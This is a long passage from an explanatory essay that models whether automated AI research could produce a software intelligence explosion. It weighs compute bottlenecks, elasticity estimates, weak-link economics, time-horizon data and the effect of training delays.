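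Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that part of the measured efficiency gain also depends on growing compute. But Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this barely inflates estimates if companies measure their progress every few months.

Another difficulty is that automation could expand the research workforce far beyond the range of any data used to estimate λ. Jones developed his model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas a developer that automates its research could multiply its workforce by hundreds within a short time. Copies of one model might also repeat each other's mistakes more often than human researchers do, which would lower λ and therefore r.

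The laboratories could supply some of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, possibly using AI instead of human labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

Suppose managers expect doubling the researchers to make progress 1.2 times as fast, and doubling the compute to make it 1.3 times as fast. Since 1.2 is 2^0.26 and 1.3 is 2^0.38, the exponent for labour, αλ, is 0.26 and the exponent for compute is 0.38. These exponents sum to a λ of 0.64, and labour accounts for about 41% of research effort. If r is 1 based on historical growth, then β is also 0.64, and the feedback order with compute fixed is 1 + 0.26 − 0.64 = 0.62.

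The answers to the third question can be used to check the model behind the calculation. These exponents imply that doubling both inputs makes progress 1.56 times as fast, so if managers gave a very different answer, the model would be wrong. Managers' guesses are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they would at least separate the effects of labour and compute, which historical growth rates cannot do.

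## Compute as a limit on automated research

Researchers can rarely tell whether a change to a training method will help without testing it. They usually train one model with the change and one without it, and may have to repeat both runs because results vary by chance. AI systems could propose far more changes than people do, but testing them takes compute. Sceptics therefore expect a developer with a fixed stock of chips to end up with many more ideas than it can test. If improvements also get harder to find, each one takes more tests than the last, and progress slows.

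The more thought can replace experiments, the less serious this problem is. A careful researcher can discard weak ideas early, try the others on small models and halt failing runs before they finish. Davidson and Houlden's formula for research effort, L^α·E^(1−α), lets AI labour (L) replace experimental compute (E) without limit. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour with the same compute always gives ten times as much research effort, even if there is only one experiment for every million AI researchers.

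### A cap on research effort

Economists have a more flexible formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

R = [α·L^ρ + (1 − α)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here L and E are multiples of their starting amounts, so R starts at 1. The weight on labour is α, and the elasticity of substitution is σ. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour, the cheapest way for a laboratory to do the same research uses about σ% more compute per researcher. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the one in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute more easily than when σ is 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarce input becomes a bottleneck.

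To see the bottleneck, hold E at 1 and let L grow without limit. Since ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and R approaches

(1 − α)^(1/ρ).

Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), the limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise research effort only 32-fold, however clever or fast they were. The table gives research effort for several values of σ, with equal weights and fixed compute.

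| Growth in AI labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.91 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| Million-fold | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit |

The columns hardly differ after a tenfold increase in labour but differ enormously after a millionfold one. Laboratories whose mix of labour and compute has changed only a little therefore provide little evidence about the cap.

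The cap also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, a ρ of −0.2 gives a cap of 7.6 instead of 32. Duplicated work also lowers the cap. Forethought's example treats research effort and the speed of progress as the same thing, so λ is 1. If λ is 0.6, as in the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress only 32^0.6 = 8 times as fast.

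### Growth under the cap

Self-sustaining acceleration ends well before research effort reaches its cap. In the example, the elasticity of research effort to labour, ε, starts at 0.5 but falls to 0.28 once labour has grown a hundredfold and to 0.20 after a thousandfold increase. The feedback order is 1 + ελ − β, so progress accelerates only while ε·r is above 1. Acceleration stops when labour has grown 5.4-fold with Davidson and Houlden's median r of 2.4, or about 9,000-fold with an r of 7.2, the top of their range.

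Automation could push a laboratory past this point at once. In the simulation, it multiplies labour by 900. With a ρ of −0.2 and the median values, progress would immediately become about four times as fast and slow down from then on.

Once labour is so abundant that R stays at its cap, the feedback order is 1 − β, as with a constant research staff, so growth slows but software has no ceiling. Suppose that software efficiency tripled every year before automation and that AI labour initially makes progress eight times as fast, the most the cap allows. With β at 0.25, software improves about 100-fold in the first year, 8-fold in the second and 4-fold in the third. After 3.2 years, the growth rate returns to its pre-automation level, but software is 4,096 times as efficient. It passes a millionfold improvement after about 14 years. Such a compute bottleneck would prevent blow-up but still allow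 several years of very fast progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for explosive growth when AI can replace human researchers but compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ = 1 | α·r above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 |

A β below 0 would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant human staff could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So in their model, an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1.

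### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu then estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company does its research as cheaply as possible, which implies

ln(E/L) = σ·ln(w/v) + constant,

where w is the wage and v is the price of compute. For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

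Whitfill and Wu have 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come partly from financial statements and partly from sources such as job advertisements, and compute prices come from cloud rental rates. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume it is always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

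With raw compute as the research input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as we would expect if compute can easily replace labour.

However, experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. In an alternative version, the research input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Training runs have grown so much that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. In this version, spending shifted towards compute because companies couldn't replace the more expensive experiments with labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

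Whitfill and Wu repeat both calculations with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

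They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the threshold of 1. With equal weights, it would imply a cap of about 300. Its standard error is 0.10, so a σ of exactly 1 would fit about as well. So even the version that favours an explosion depends on how one measures the price of compute.

The version with frontier-sized experiments has a more basic problem, which is that the number of such experiments never changes if research compute is always one-third of training compute. The data therefore contain no real information about how companies responded to having more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Its close fit to the data doesn't make it more reliable, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

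On the other hand, if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not change σ, but it changes it completely. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They also warn that a few years of data from four companies are unreliable, and that the model treats all labour as equally skilled. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

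### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

Sceptics have also used values of σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which implies a cap of about 6. According to Forethought, economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps between about 2 and 100. Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research.

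One fair objection to using the estimates is that most come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. But this isn't evidence of a weak bottleneck, because assuming a σ of 1 would be just as large an extrapolation.

Davidson also notes that studies over longer periods tend to find a higher σ. He cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that people gradually invent production methods that suit whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But a new way of doing research may itself need testing, so a shortage of compute could delay the reorganisation too.

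The economic estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. If that is right, a cap of 5.7 is too low even without superhuman researchers. But the sample is small, and nobody has observed such a laboratory.

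Davidson thinks a cap below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He reasons that abundant labour could improve every part of the training process, design much better experiments and make do with smaller ones. There may also be several routes to better AI, such as generating better data or giving a finished model better tools, and a shortage of compute would have to block all of them. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap. A route that needs few experiments may also offer smaller gains.

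His most important reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with such models. Experiments and AI labour then both grow in proportion to S. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the bottleneck disappears and progress again accelerates if r is above 1.

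Better software allows more experiments on the same compute only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain useful. If experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, their number is limited by the ratio of experimental to training compute, which better software doesn't change. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer frontier-sized experiments, yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers also grew and could have made up for the missing experiments.

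Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion early on but could well stop it after software has improved by a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite any bottleneck. His conclusions depend mostly on his range for ρ, which is based on his view of the plausible maximum speed.

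### Greenblatt's argument from history

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different objection, based on the unequal growth of labour and compute. He roughly estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition system, while labour grew by only three or four. The production function treats labour and compute symmetrically, so if σ were well below 1, labour should by now be a severe bottleneck and extra compute nearly worthless.

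If labour and compute had equal weight in 2012, compute has since grown about 30,000 times as much as labour, and σ is 0.71, then compute's share of research spending should have fallen below 2%. With a σ of 0.83, it should be about 11%. At OpenAI it is about two-thirds. We could instead choose the weights to match today's share, but with a σ of 0.71, labour's share in 2012 would then have been less than 1%. Hiring more researchers at the time would have achieved almost nothing, which is hard to believe.

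Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against a low σ when raw compute is the input. The argument is much weaker if the input is frontier-sized experiments, because the number of these experiments has not grown by eight orders of magnitude and may have fallen. Companies would then have to spend more and more on compute to keep running the same number of experiments, which fits their budgets.

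Greenblatt also imagines a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think a tenth as fast and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expects it would make progress perhaps a tenth as fast. If so, it would be surprising if the benefits of better and faster researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Someone who believes compute is the bottleneck can answer that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. Current staff might then happen to be near the point where compute becomes the main constraint. Davidson finds that coincidence implausible but not impossible. Greenblatt allows that, under a different, asymmetric formula, the gains from labour could be limited to about tenfold at any level of compute, but he is sceptical that the limit is so low.

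Experiments could give better evidence than either the history or the thought experiment. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. They also suggest testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. If small results carry over reliably, a laboratory needs few large experiments. A third proposal is to vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much of past software progress came from each. But testing an algorithm at the scale of the most advanced models takes as much compute as training one, and few organisations have that much.

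### Better choice of experiments

If AI systems choose experiments better than people do, the same compute produces more progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability directly with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. An AI model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate coding agent always writes and runs the code, so programming skill has little influence on the score. Each attempt can use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

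Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and limits, and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much compute the model and the expert needed for the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

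If each doubling of the software level S also multiplies the yield of an experiment by 2^q, the effective number of experiments grows as S^q. When σ and q are both below 1, experiments grow more slowly than labour and eventually determine the pace of progress, which accelerates if q·r is above 1. Research effort has a cap only if q is zero.

We can roughly estimate q with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since December 2025, efficiency on TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on this index. According to Cunningham and colleagues, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. If better software has the same effect as more compute, q is about 1, and experiments hardly slow the loop. The uncertainty in the TasteVal trend alone gives a range for q of about 0.5 to 1.5. The trend before December 2025 gives a q of only 0.3, and r would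 then have to be above 3.5.

However, the tasks are much easier to measure than real AI research, because each has a clear score that takes minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts had not attempted this harder version. The experiments also ran one at a time on a single chip, whereas leading companies run many at once on thousands of chips. Finally, the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving.

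Another measure from the same tests shows no acceleration. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', ignoring the compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends are compatible, probably because scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better model can match an expert's final score many hours sooner. Models have become more efficient, but this doesn't mean they are finding solutions far beyond those of the experts. None of the 540 solutions that models chose to submit had a component that was new to the research literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

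Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether additional thinking could replace experiments. They made Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for results, which raised its total cost by 53% and its efficiency by an estimated 38%, though the interval for the efficiency gain includes zero. In a separate test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. The best models closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. A laboratory can skip an experiment if it can predict the result, but some uncertainty will remain however good the predictions get. At some point, better choices and predictions will have saved all the compute they can, and q will fall towards zero.

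### Training compute and scale-dependent algorithms

A fixed stock of chips also limits the largest model a developer can train, which may slow software progress because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important improvements from small modern models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested raised the training efficiency of these small models by a factor of less than ten.

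Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they extrapolated to levels of compute typical of 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale.

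The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap between LSTMs and transformers. The study also leaves out reasoning models and other advances after 2023. Still, it shows why much of the measured progress in software may come from growing compute. If developers train an unchanged modern design with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to a standard transformer.

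If gains depend on scale in this way, progress could stall when training compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Modellers usually assume that capability, C, equals S·T, where T is training compute. Suppose instead that

C = min(S, T)·T,

where min(S, T) is the smaller of the two. With T at 100, raising S from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising S further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little training compute to use the better algorithms. If T also rises to 1,000, capability jumps to a million.

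With fixed chips, capability in this model stops at T². If the number and skill of AI researchers depend on capability, AI labour stops growing too. Researchers may continue to discover better algorithms, but these algorithms don't make the next AI system more capable. This saturation is a stricter limit than the shortage of experimental compute, under which software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The real relationship presumably lies between this case and the usual assumption, since some of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested work about equally well at every scale.

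Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more compute than anyone had, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for ways to get more from small training runs instead, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then be weak evidence of what is possible with fixed compute.

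Such a change of direction would face a practical difficulty, because an algorithm whose advantage appears only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the existing method. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that laboratories could rely on ever smaller experiments, at least when they are looking for major new designs. The difficulty matters less for algorithms that work well in small runs, since laboratories can test those with little compute. The gain of less than tenfold at small scale suggests that such algorithms are hard to find, but the leading companies had little reason to look for them while their compute was growing so quickly.

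## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

Even with plenty of compute, a laboratory may be limited by the work that only people can do. Suppose AI can write code and run experiments almost instantly, but only people can choose which problems to work on, a task that used to take a tenth of their time. If every project needs the same amount of this work and the whole staff switches to it, the laboratory can finish ten times as many projects as before. Better AI can't raise that number unless it can also choose problems.

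### Weak links in the economy

In economics, a weak link is a task that holds back all the others. Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993, partly inspired by the Challenger disaster, in which faulty rubber seals destroyed a space shuttle. Tasks are weak links if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1.

In a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines take over a growing share of the tasks involved in producing goods and ideas. The remaining human tasks can hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both kinds of production.

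Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what partial automation is worth. Suppose that some tasks account for a share s of all costs, and that machines become infinitely productive at them while nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third of the economy. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by 238% if σ is 0.75.

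Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones's essay also notes that many earlier inventions automated parts of research, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year.

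Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the search for ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. They set σ at 0.3. If machines improve as fast relative to workers as they have across US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

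The outcome depends on a number, Φ, which has a threshold of 1, like r for software. In the simulations it is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ))/3%,

where 0.5% is the yearly improvement of human workers, 3% is the initial growth of output and x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. An x of 1.7% in the first version gives a Φ of about 1 (more exactly 0.95), and an x of 4% in the second gives about 2.

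Growth can explode even if machines never take over every task. In the main form of the computer version, people always have some tasks left, but their share shrinks towards zero. If people were always needed for 3% of tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve. In the version based on US business, the two cases are indistinguishable for 75 years.

Both values of x come from history, and AI may automate work faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are also rough, because they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines performed in each year.

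### The limit on partly automated research

Now let α stand for the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and L for a fixed number of human researchers. Suppose that AI can do its share of the tasks in unlimited quantities. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, this multiplies research effort by (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). But people can also move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which gives each remaining task 1/(1 − α) times as many people. Multiplying the two effects gives the upper limit that Tadepalli derives:

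R ≤ L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −2, so automating 90% of the tasks allows at most 100 times the original human effort, and automating 95% allows at most 400 times. The limit quadruples because the share of tasks left to people halves. With σ at 0.3, the limits are 27 and 72 times. The limits are also lower if people lack the skills to move to the remaining tasks. If nobody moves, they are 10 and 20 times with σ at 0.5.

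The formula also shows how fast automation has to advance. If r is 1, research effort must triple every year to keep software tripling every year. With a fixed staff and σ at 0.5, the limit triples each year only if the human share of tasks shrinks by 42% a year (a factor of √3). A laboratory that has automated 90% of its research would have to reach 94% after one year, 97% after two and 98% after three. With σ at 0.3, the human share would have to shrink by 54% a year.

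*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* reaches a similar conclusion in a model with several research sectors, where bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Automation would have to advance more than ten times as fast as the 4% a year in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, but their simulated economy includes work such as rewiring old buildings and caring for patients with dementia. Most AI research happens on computers, so AI could plausibly take it over much faster.

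### Two conditions for an explosion

Unlimited AI labour is unrealistic when compute is fixed. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli's model connects these three factors to the feedback loop.

In the model, a higher software level, S, makes AI more efficient, so the work each chip can do on automated tasks grows as S^η. It also makes AI more capable, so the share of tasks left to people shrinks as S^(−μ). The number of human researchers and the stock of inference compute stay fixed.

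The table shows why neither effect is enough. It assumes σ is 0.5 and gives total research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone. AI labour is in multiples of the human staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 10 | AI labour of 100 | AI labour of 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 95% | 11 | 87 | 294 | 400 |
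| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI becomes more efficient but can still do only 90% of research tasks, research effort never exceeds 100. If AI learns to do more tasks but its labour stays at 100, the same AI researchers are spread over more tasks, and effort never exceeds 101, the sum of human and AI labour. In both cases effort levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

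When both improve, research effort eventually grows as S^m, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). The feedback order is then 1 + λm − β, and it exceeds 1 only if both of these ratios do:

- efficiency returns: λη/β
- capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β)

If AI labour is proportional to the software level, η is 1 and the efficiency returns equal r. With η at 1, let λ be 0.6, β 0.5 and σ 0.5, so that the efficiency returns are 1.2. If each doubling of software removes 19% of the remaining human tasks, μ is 0.3 and the capability returns are 0.72. The feedback order then settles at 0.86 and growth slows. If each doubling removes 34%, the capability returns are 1.44 and the order is 1.1. Faster automation would not raise the order further, because efficiency would then be the constraint.

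The software level can blow up in this model even though the human share never reaches zero. With σ at 0.5, every halving of the human share quadruples the limit on research effort, whether the share falls from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. This result assumes that μ stays constant. If people always had to do 1% of the tasks, effort could never exceed 10,000 times its original level, and the software level would not blow up, though it could still accelerate for a long time first.

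### Estimates from recent progress

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent growth rates. The efficiency returns are the 1.07 given earlier. The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

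The time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software, or 0.88 a year, and the rest to growing training compute. A 1% longer horizon is estimated to shrink the human share of tasks by 1.31%, so software progress shrinks that share at a rate of 1.16, or by 69% a year. Research effort has been growing at a rate of 0.86. With σ at 0.61, the human share needs to shrink at a rate of only 0.39 × 0.86, or 0.335, to keep up. The capability returns are the ratio of the actual rate to the required one, about 1.16/0.335, or 3.45.

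On these figures, AI meets both conditions, though it barely meets one of them. Tadepalli then draws all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither met | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion, and different choices would change it. For example, if Tadepalli's four estimates of efficiency progress had equal weights, the efficiency condition would hold in roughly 42% of draws instead of 56%. It would hold in roughly 74% if Tadepalli used only the inference estimate. The simulation also assumes that the model is correct.

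That model makes an explosion look more likely than it is because it leaves out experimental and training compute, and a shortage of either could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. It may also make an explosion look less likely than it is, because it leaves out one driven by AI with better research judgement than any person and treats such judgement only as more efficient work on an existing task.

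The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements matter. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Both conditions hold in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

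### From time horizons to automated tasks

The high estimate of capability returns depends on a long extrapolation. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, its time horizon, and none beyond it. Tadepalli also assumes that the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). With k estimated at 1.31, the value used above, each doubling of the time horizon removes 60% of the remaining human work.

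This value of k comes from METR's test tasks that take people more than four hours. Only 15 of them have measured completion times, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the fit includes tasks of one to four hours, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling removes only 30% of the remaining work. The capability returns are then 1.4, still enough for an explosion. But if σ is also 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the returns drop to 0.76.

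The estimate of k may well be too high. METR's research-engineering tasks had an eight-hour limit, and only five of the 31 tasks in the suite estimated to take eight hours or more have measured times. Long tasks are rare in the data partly because they are difficult to test, but a real research project can take months. Tadepalli's highest value for k, 1.87, comes from a study that asked software developers for jobs of at most two hours, so it also leaves out long tasks.

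How long a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Deciding whether to abandon a line of research might take an experienced person an hour and still be harder for AI than a full day of programming. If many research tasks are like this, time horizons could keep doubling while the share of research left to humans hardly shrinks. The choice of a 50% success rate matters less, because the horizon for 80% success has grown at the same pace.

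Direct measurements would avoid most of these problems. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Ratings for each task over several years would show whether the remaining human work is shrinking by close to 69% a year.

### Improvements within AI's reach

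In Tadepalli's model, the same research tasks recur, so AI that has learned to do one keeps contributing. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead compares improvements to apples on a tree. Each apple can be picked only once, and AI can reach only the lower branches.

Let h be the share of improvements within AI's reach. If a laboratory spends x on people and y on AI, and they find improvements at rates b and a, the share still undiscovered is

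h·e^(−bx − ay) + (1 − h)·e^(−bx).

Suppose AI can find only 60% of the possible improvements, but finds them five times as fast as people for the same money. Working alone, it stays ahead of an equally well-funded human team until each has found about 59% of all the improvements. The human team then overtakes it, because AI has almost nothing left that it can find. A laboratory would get the most for its money by using AI until it had found half of all the improvements, then spending the rest of its budget on people.

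After the switch, people reduce the remaining share at the same proportional rate as they would have without AI. AI has therefore given the laboratory a single jump forward without permanently speeding it up. A more capable model brings another jump, and with frequent releases the jumps could look like smooth progress.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in spring 2026, AI could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the same AI again would add less. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes but did not consider them groundbreaking.

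A public competition to train a small model quickly shows a similar difference in depth between AI-assisted and human improvements. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the improvements made with AI saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people developed, saved 21%. AI has advanced considerably since those two improvements, but TasteVal gives little evidence about the highest branches because none of the models' solutions contained a new component.

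A series of jumps can still become an explosion, because the improvements that AI finds go into the next model and extend its reach. Let f be the density of undiscovered improvements just above the current reach, and c the extra reach that each one brings. If AI does all the work, each gain in reach leads to a gain f·c times as large in the next generation. The gains keep growing if f·c is 1.2, but if it is 0.8 they shrink, and all later gains add up to only four times the first.

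The density f may vary with height, so progress could accelerate where improvements are dense and then stall where they are sparse. An average value of r from past research would not reveal this. The model also leaves out experimental compute, the help that AI gives to human researchers, and the possibility that human discoveries create new openings for AI.

The two models differ on what happens when a laboratory doubles its AI labour without making the AI more capable. In Tadepalli's model, research speeds up for as long as the extra labour remains, unless human tasks are already the bottleneck. In Cunningham and Shetty's, the AI finds the same improvements sooner and then finds no more. A laboratory could test this by giving some teams twice as many AI researchers and checking whether their advantage lasts for months or disappears after a few weeks.

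## Delays, limits on parallel work and ceilings on efficiency

Most of the equations so far assume that better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, a developer often has to train a new model before its automated researchers improve, and GovAI notes that training can take three months or more.

### Fixed delays and blow-up

Let τ be the time between an improvement and its effect on research. The feedback equation becomes

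dx/dt = x(t − τ)^p,

where x(t − τ) is the level one delay ago. During the first interval of length τ, the right-hand side depends only on levels from before the start, which are known and finite, so x rises by a finite amount. The second interval depends only on the first, so x stays finite there too, and the same holds for every later interval. While τ stays fixed, x cannot blow up, however large p is.

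Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose that p is 2, τ is 1 and x was 1 until time 0. Without the delay, x would reach infinity after one time unit. With the delay, x is 2 after one unit, 4.3 after two, 13 after three, 78 after four and about 1,600 after five. Eventually the number of digits almost doubles with each unit. This is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of x grows exponentially.

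Jones's equation gives the same result if only AI labour lags behind:

dS/dt = c·S(t − τ)^λ·S(t)^(1−β).

The delayed factor is known in advance, and the current level has an exponent below 1, which is too weak to cause blow-up.

Blow-up becomes possible again if the cycles shorten fast enough. If the first cycle takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into two and a half years. Software blows up within that time if every cycle improves it by at least some fixed factor. If cycles can never take less than a week, blow-up is impossible, but a laboratory could still complete 52 cycles in a year.

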